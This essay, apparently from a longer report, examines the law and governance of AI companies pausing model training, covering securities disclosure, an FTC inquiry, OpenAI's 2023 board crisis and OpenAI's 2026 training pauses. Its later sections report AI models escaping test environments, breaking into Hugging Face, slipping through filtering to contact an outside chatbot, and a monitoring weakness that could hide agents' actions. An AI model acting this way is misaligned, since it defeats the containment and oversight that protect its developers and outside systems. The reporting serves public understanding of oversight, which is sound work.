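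A newly listed company would have to disclose a material pause no later than its next quarterly report, which is due within 45 days of the quarter's end. In that report, it would have to discuss any known uncertainty reasonably likely to have a material effect on its business, and update its risk factors. It should also give the real reason for the pause. If it blamed scheduling instead, it would be making a false statement rather than just staying silent.

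In this example, the company waits to announce its pause. On 1 March, the chief executive tells a conference that training is "on schedule". The company announces the pause on 22 March, and the stock drops to $80.

| Investor | Likely position under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|
| Bought in December and kept the shares | No claim; bought before any misleading statement |
| Bought on 20 February | Weak claim, unless the court finds a duty to update the January forecast |
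| Bought on 5 March | Strong claim if the chief executive knew that training had stopped |
| Bought on 25 March | No claim; the company had already announced the pause |

The December investor has lost as much as anyone but cannot sue for fraud over a fall in price alone. The March investor does not have to prove that he heard the chief executive speak. Under *Basic*, courts presume that the price of a widely traded stock reflects public statements, though the company can try to rebut that presumption. If the March investor bought a million shares and the pause caused the whole fall, he lost $20 million.

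He might recover less, because Congress capped damages at the difference between the price an investor paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. If the stock recovered and averaged $92 over that period, he could claim no more than $8 million. A short pause that reassured investors could therefore leave them with little to sue for, even if the company had handled the announcement badly.

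Almost all of the liability in this example comes from the chief executive's remark on 1 March. If the company had announced the pause in February and explained it truthfully, the stock might still have dropped to $80, but investors would have had a weak case.

### Breaking a pause pledge

A company also takes a legal risk if it advertises a pause pledge and then ignores it. Because changing one's mind is not fraud, investors would have to show that the company never meant to keep the pledge, or that it went on describing safeguards it had stopped using.

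The coal company Massey Energy had told investors that safety came first and that its accident rates were improving. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Investors sued, alleging that Massey had been breaking safety rules throughout. A federal judge let the case go ahead, and Massey's new owner settled it for $265 million. Goldman Sachs investors also sued, over the bank's claims about managing conflicts of interest, but in 2023 an appeals court ended their class action because the statements were too generic to have kept the share price up.

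The two cases give companies a reason to keep their pledges vague. Investors could check a promise to stop at a measured level of capability against the company's own test results. They would find it much harder to check OpenAI's statement that its response to an unacceptable risk "may include" stopping, or Favaro and Clark's that Anthropic would "expect" to pause if its rivals did. Anthropic warned investors that plaintiffs could cite its public statements about the dangers of AI, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

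Securities suits are also a poor way to make a company keep its pledge. Investors have no losses until the share price falls, and ignoring a pledge could well raise the price. They would probably sue only after an accident or a leak, and they would ask for money. By then, the training the pledge was supposed to stop might have been finished for months.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

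Consumer protection law could apply to a broken pledge sooner. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, without proving intent or a fall in the share price. It can obtain orders that bind a company for years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC order about its privacy promises.

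The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

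If the FTC compares what the companies said about their safeguards with what happened inside the companies, it could do the same with a pause pledge. The reported requests do not single out such pledges, however, and an investigation does not mean the FTC has accused anyone of wrongdoing. The companies would probably reply that they addressed their pledges to governments and the public, and that few people choose a chatbot because its maker has pledged to pause. That defense seems fairly good for ordinary users, but it is weaker for a bank or hospital that chose a supplier partly for its reputation for caution.

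### What investors asked for

The most prominent investor to object to Anthropic's plans was New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine. In October 2026 he wrote to Amodei, urging him to delay the public offering until Anthropic had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He did not ask the company to pause training its models. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Levine argued that the same caution should apply to the timing of the offering, according to 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026).

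Levine, who oversees pension funds with $330 billion in assets, warned Anthropic in a letter that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could badly damage the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). He cited Anthropic's own reports that autonomous models might sabotage code or help with fraud, according to 方's *Anthropic 拚 2 兆美元 IPO 紐約審計長警告 AI 風險* (2026). The city's funds held only about $7 million of Anthropic's stock, so Levine had little leverage beyond publicity. Anthropic still opened talks with him, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). It went public about five weeks after the letter.

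Other investors wanted more stock than Anthropic had planned to sell. On 17 November the company was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later it priced 980 million shares at $83. Buyers had access to 94 pages of warnings and still paid more than the top of the range. They may have judged the risks worth taking or treated the warnings as the usual legal caution. If many of them did not take the possibility of a pause seriously, a pause could make the share price fall a long way, though Anthropic could still cite its warnings in court.

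Chakravorti criticizes Anthropic for describing harms only as possible costs to itself. He wants it to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could do to everyone else. He argues that a public benefit corporation already owes the public some account of these harms, and that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts rather than results. Some of his examples have little to do with Anthropic, such as a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands. His proposal would add disclosure but would not give anyone new power to stop a dangerous project.

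Disclosure law also does not require a company to act on the dangers it describes in its prospectus. Anthropic can tell investors that its models may escape human control, continue training them, and still comply with securities law, as long as its disclosures were accurate and complete.

### What OpenAI would face on listing

OpenAI had also filed for a public offering by June 2026, and by late October it was expected to list in 2027, according to Parekh. Altman had called a listing "ill-advised" in September, Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. While OpenAI stays private, its investors can sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5 but not under Section 11, and it need not publish quarterly reports. Its largest investors can also negotiate for non-public information.

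In a public offering, OpenAI's forecasts would carry more risk than Anthropic's did. If OpenAI gave buyers its projection of almost tenfold revenue growth by 2030, or its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, the statutory safe harbor would not apply. It would need to explain that it might stop before reaching the target, and that its directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests on safety questions. If the prospectus stated this rule, buyers could hardly claim that a safety pause went against what they had been led to expect.

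Altman would also have to be careful what he said in public, because securities law restricts what a company may say to promote its stock around an offering. When Google was preparing to list in 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with its founders, and Google then added the whole article to its prospectus. An offhand promise to pause, or never to pause, could create a similar problem for OpenAI.

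After listing, OpenAI would need to include the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee in its process for deciding what to tell investors. Lawyers would have to decide quickly whether a request from the committee to delay a model was material. If nobody told the lawyers about the request, an executive might assure investors that a launch was on track while the committee was holding it back.

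## Three episodes that tested boards and investors

No court has yet had to decide whether an AI company's board may pause, so the evidence of how investors, staff and partners would react to a pause comes from events at the companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive but could not make the decision last. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. Later that summer OpenAI stopped some of its training.

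### November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. They were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

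The directors did not need anyone's permission to dismiss Altman, because the nonprofit fully controlled the business under OpenAI's old structure. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

Within days, about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fried and Reiter. They wanted Altman back and the board gone, and Sutskever signed their letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of the employees and played a central part in the negotiations.

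Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI's board even though it had no power to vote out directors. California law voids most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so Microsoft could hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. It also had a license to much of OpenAI's technology and ran the servers OpenAI depended on. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing those servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed".

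Some investors were pulling out of a plan to buy employees' shares, and some considered valuing their OpenAI stakes at zero. The board gave way within five days, and Altman returned. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### Employees paid in shares

*Amoral Drift* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why listed companies abandon social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company, planning to raise its profits by polluting more. A small stockholder may dislike the pollution, but her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she takes the money. Managers who expect such bids may pollute more before any bid arrives, to keep the share price up and protect their jobs.

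OpenAI had no public stockholders in 2023, so the chapter attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", people or companies that supply something essential to the business and also own a share of its future profits. At OpenAI these were the researchers, who supplied scarce skills, and Microsoft, which supplied computing power.

Startups create superstakeholders by paying employees partly in shares, because they can't afford to pay them fully in cash. An employee who earns only a salary has some reason to favor caution, since a stable company will keep paying it. An employee with shares also gains if a risky project succeeds. Most workers would still worry about losing their jobs if the project failed, but an AI researcher in 2023 could find another job almost immediately. The staff therefore wanted what stockholders usually want, and unlike stockholders, they could stop the work by leaving.

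Employees had a lot of money at stake. When the share sale finally closed in February 2024, the investment firm Thrive Capital bought shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring any shares issued in between, an employee with stock worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could now sell it for about $2.8 million. If the board had held out and the staff had left, the same stock might have been worth nothing.

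This explanation fits the events, but so do others. The board never gave the staff a full account of its reasons. Many employees admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse, and it was hard not to sign a letter that nearly every colleague had signed. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that its account of what happened is speculative.

Events in 2026 suggest that staff with shares don't always push for speed. By then OpenAI's valuation was more than ten times higher, yet employees of several AI companies signed the public letter asking for a way to slow down. After the attack on Hugging Face that July, the software executive Dan Shipper said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that there was "a lot of real concern internally" from researchers. Staff may object less to a slowdown than to a board that acts suddenly and doesn't explain itself.

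*Amoral Drift* considers two ways to weaken the pressure. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety targets over three years and fewer if it had accidents. But whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay, and some dangers might appear long after the employees had collected their shares. Or the company could pay staff in cash, borrowing cheaply from lenders who cared about its mission, with loans that would convert into stock if the founders abandoned that mission. Few lenders would accept such terms, and the sums OpenAI and Anthropic now raise make this kind of borrowing look impractical.

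### Whether safety was the reason for the dismissal

Fried and Reiter say the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, also report that safety concerns were given as a reason.

WilmerHale disagreed, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. It found that the board removed Altman because of a loss of trust between him and the directors, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a few days, also said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

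Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account and WilmerHale's may conflict less than they appear to, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about safety cannot oversee it, even if they don't disagree with him about any particular model. WilmerHale worked for a board that had kept Altman in his job, and OpenAI did not publish the firm's full report, so its conclusion deserves some caution.

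The public evidence does not show that the dismissal was an attempt to stop dangerous research. The directors did not order a training pause or publish a finding that a model was unsafe. If they had done either, more staff might have sided with them.

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe" by the dismissal. They count Sutskever and the former technology chief, Mira Murati, among the most safety-minded researchers, and both later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter may be right, but Sutskever left six months after the dismissal and Murati ten, and the two may have had other reasons.

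### June 2026: the government withdraws two of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order concerned access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic may have withdrawn the models from everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. It restored the models on 1 July.

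Anthropic's directors had no real decision to make, because customers and suppliers could not have required the company to break export law, and stockholders could not easily have blamed the board for obeying it.

Fortune reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its public offering on 1 June. The order took away the company's best products less than two weeks later.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing anyway. It was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, according to 刘, and by the end of July sales were running at more than $65 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion.

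The withdrawal may still have cost Anthropic revenue without this being visible in these totals. Revenue of $11.5 billion a quarter is about $126 million a day, or $2.4 billion over the 19 days. If sales fell by a tenth while the models were unavailable, Anthropic lost about $240 million, and if they fell by half, about $1.2 billion. Either loss would be hard to see in quarterly figures that were rising by more than $5 billion. Anthropic could also have lost some customers permanently and still reported higher revenue.

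Customers had probably not had time to become dependent on the newest model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr, so if Fable 5 was one of the two models, customers had used it for less than two weeks. They could also go back to older Claude models. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had built into their software over a year would do much more damage.

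Anthropic was still able to raise money after the withdrawal. Five months later, investors bought more of its stock than it had first offered, at a price above the planned range. The models had been back on sale since July, and investors could treat the order as a problem with the government that the company had resolved.

A board that withdrew its own models might get a worse reception, since customers could blame only the company. The company would also lose more ground to its rivals than in June, when the government was also restraining OpenAI. Lawfare reported that OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

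### Summer 2026: OpenAI stops some of its training

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a cybersecurity benchmark, with their usual restrictions switched off to measure their full ability. The models found a previously unknown security flaw, escaped the test environment and probed Hugging Face for about four and a half days before breaking in, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026).

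On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some work soon resumed under tighter security, but OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In RL, a model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards its successes.

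A second warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had critical cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal, as Cailian Press explained. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules.

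OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for more evidence that its models were aligned. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons.

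The two weeks were probably over by then, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training, as if the pause had not yet begun. Outsiders, including any small investors OpenAI had not told privately, therefore seem to have learned of the main pause after it had ended.

OpenAI's executives appear to have made the decision. Altman said he thought it was "a good time to slow down", and the company's announcement does not mention a vote by its board or by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Altman also wrote that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

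The only commitment that pushed OpenAI toward a pause was its own Preparedness Framework. According to Forlini, the framework had committed the company to pausing a model's development at the critical level. But OpenAI let some Astra training continue in environments that met the new standard, and prioritized moving safety and alignment work to them. Because OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached the critical level, it could argue that a full stop was not yet required.

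The company also set a standing rule for later emergencies. If the monitoring system flags a model as having probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A short pause is therefore an operating decision that managers could make long before directors had time to meet.

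### What the pause cost OpenAI

OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is tiny compared with the $12.3 billion the company lost in a single quarter.

Monitoring will cost more over time. It adds an estimated 20% to the inference computing it covers. Inference means running a model to produce answers, and RL training needs a lot of it because the model has to make many attempts. If 100 chips are running a model, another 20 are needed to monitor it. A company with no spare chips would have to cut the monitored work to about 83 chips and use the other 17 for monitoring. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, suggests that OpenAI might eventually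 raise its prices to pay for this.

The pause was narrow. Work on products and other research continued, and in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). So a pause can leave most of a company's research running, including research done by AI agents.

The pause also did little to delay Astra. 刘 reported that Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later releases. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket were less sure and cut the odds of an August release to 13%. By 8 September, about a month after the possible critical finding, OpenAI's finance chief was promoting the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, as the "most intelligent and aligned" in the world (Friar, 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*).

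### How investors, suppliers and rivals reacted

Some of OpenAI's investors were unhappy about its growth that August. Revenue had risen 18% from the first quarter to the second, while the operating loss had grown by about a third. According to 刘, investors had hoped OpenAI would do more to catch up with Anthropic. ifanr, citing TIME, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $40 billion, compared with Anthropic's $65 billion.

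The accounts by Forlini, Deutscher and 刘 do not mention any investor or supplier objecting to the pause. That is weak evidence that none did, because a large investor with a complaint would probably call Altman before talking to a reporter. Suppliers had little reason to complain, since OpenAI still owed them for its computing capacity and was using most of it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is both a supplier and an investor, even said in September that AI labs unable to control their systems should shut down, though that was easy to say when no lab was about to do so.

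OpenAI's employees, who had revolted in 2023, did not revolt over the pause. This time their managers had chosen the pause and explained it, and it did not threaten the value of the employees' shares. OpenAI then raised money at a higher valuation in November.

OpenAI's main rivals did not join the pause. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim was open to doubt, because Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside systems during three of its safety tests. That same week, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay arguing for spreading superintelligent AI as widely as possible.

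OpenAI avoided an antitrust risk by acting alone. US law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like one. TechSpot reported that Altman's later support for Amodei's call for slower development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

### A second pause and the restart

OpenAI's largest run was still on hold on 26 August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 20 September a research model escaped the company's restrictions again. It found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question.

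The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and TechSpot reported that someone took about two and a half more hours to stop the run by hand. The run lasted far longer than the 30-minute rule, then only a month old, was meant to allow.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. This pause was broader than the summer's. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a replacement in a fresh run. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the repaired environments and found more flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

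The article does not say whether this included the run held back in August. OpenAI could have started that run before the September escape, on 1 October, or later, so the length of its most expensive delay is uncertain.

### A safety pause or a failing run

Some people doubted that safety was the only reason for the August pause. 刘 reported that online commenters, who had noticed several managers leaving OpenAI, wondered whether safety pauses would become the standard excuse for disappointing training runs. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has paused for safety or because a training run disappointed. Others dismissed the announcement as marketing, and Cailian Press called such announcements the latest fashion in showing off powerful models.

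The suspicion had some basis. Altman had told TIME that OpenAI was behind where it wanted to be in pretraining research, and the company might have wanted to explain that shortfall away.

But most of the evidence supports OpenAI's account. Hugging Face confirmed the attack, and the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in its own tests. Astra was on sale within weeks, so that model had not failed. OpenAI described the run it was holding back as "planned", which suggests that the run had not begun and so could not yet have gone badly.

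Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts, but only if they see the right information. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this. To tell whether a company had paused a training run because it was dangerous or because it was going badly, evaluators would also need to see how well the model was learning.

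Investors may mistake an honest company's safety pause for a sign of technical failure and lower the value of its stock. A board could reduce that risk by letting evaluators see the training results and publish what they find.

### How much these episodes say about automated research

Automated research caused none of these events. OpenAI's case came closest, because the company listed "rapid progress in our internal research" among its reasons for urgently needing better safeguards. But it stopped training because of break-ins and cyberattack abilities. Outsiders could at least understand the danger of a break-in that had already happened, whereas a board worried about an automated researcher might have to act on test results alone.

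OpenAI's 2023 board was trying to replace a chief executive, so its defeat shows how staff and a powerful partner can resist directors, but not how they would respond to a pause. The government ordered Anthropic's withdrawal, so that episode doesn't show whether the company's board would ever choose to withdraw. OpenAI chose to stop twice, but only for two weeks in the summer and less than two weeks in September. Neither stop lasted long enough for the company to run short of money, lose many customers or fall a model generation behind.

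Automated research could also change who has power over a board. OpenAI's employees won in 2023 because the company could not build its models without them. If AI agents did most of the research, a mass resignation would be less of a threat. Directors could then impose a pause that staff opposed, but employees who wanted a pause would have less power to force one on their executives. Companies that supply computing power would still be hard to replace, and Microsoft used its position in 2023 to help bring Altman back.
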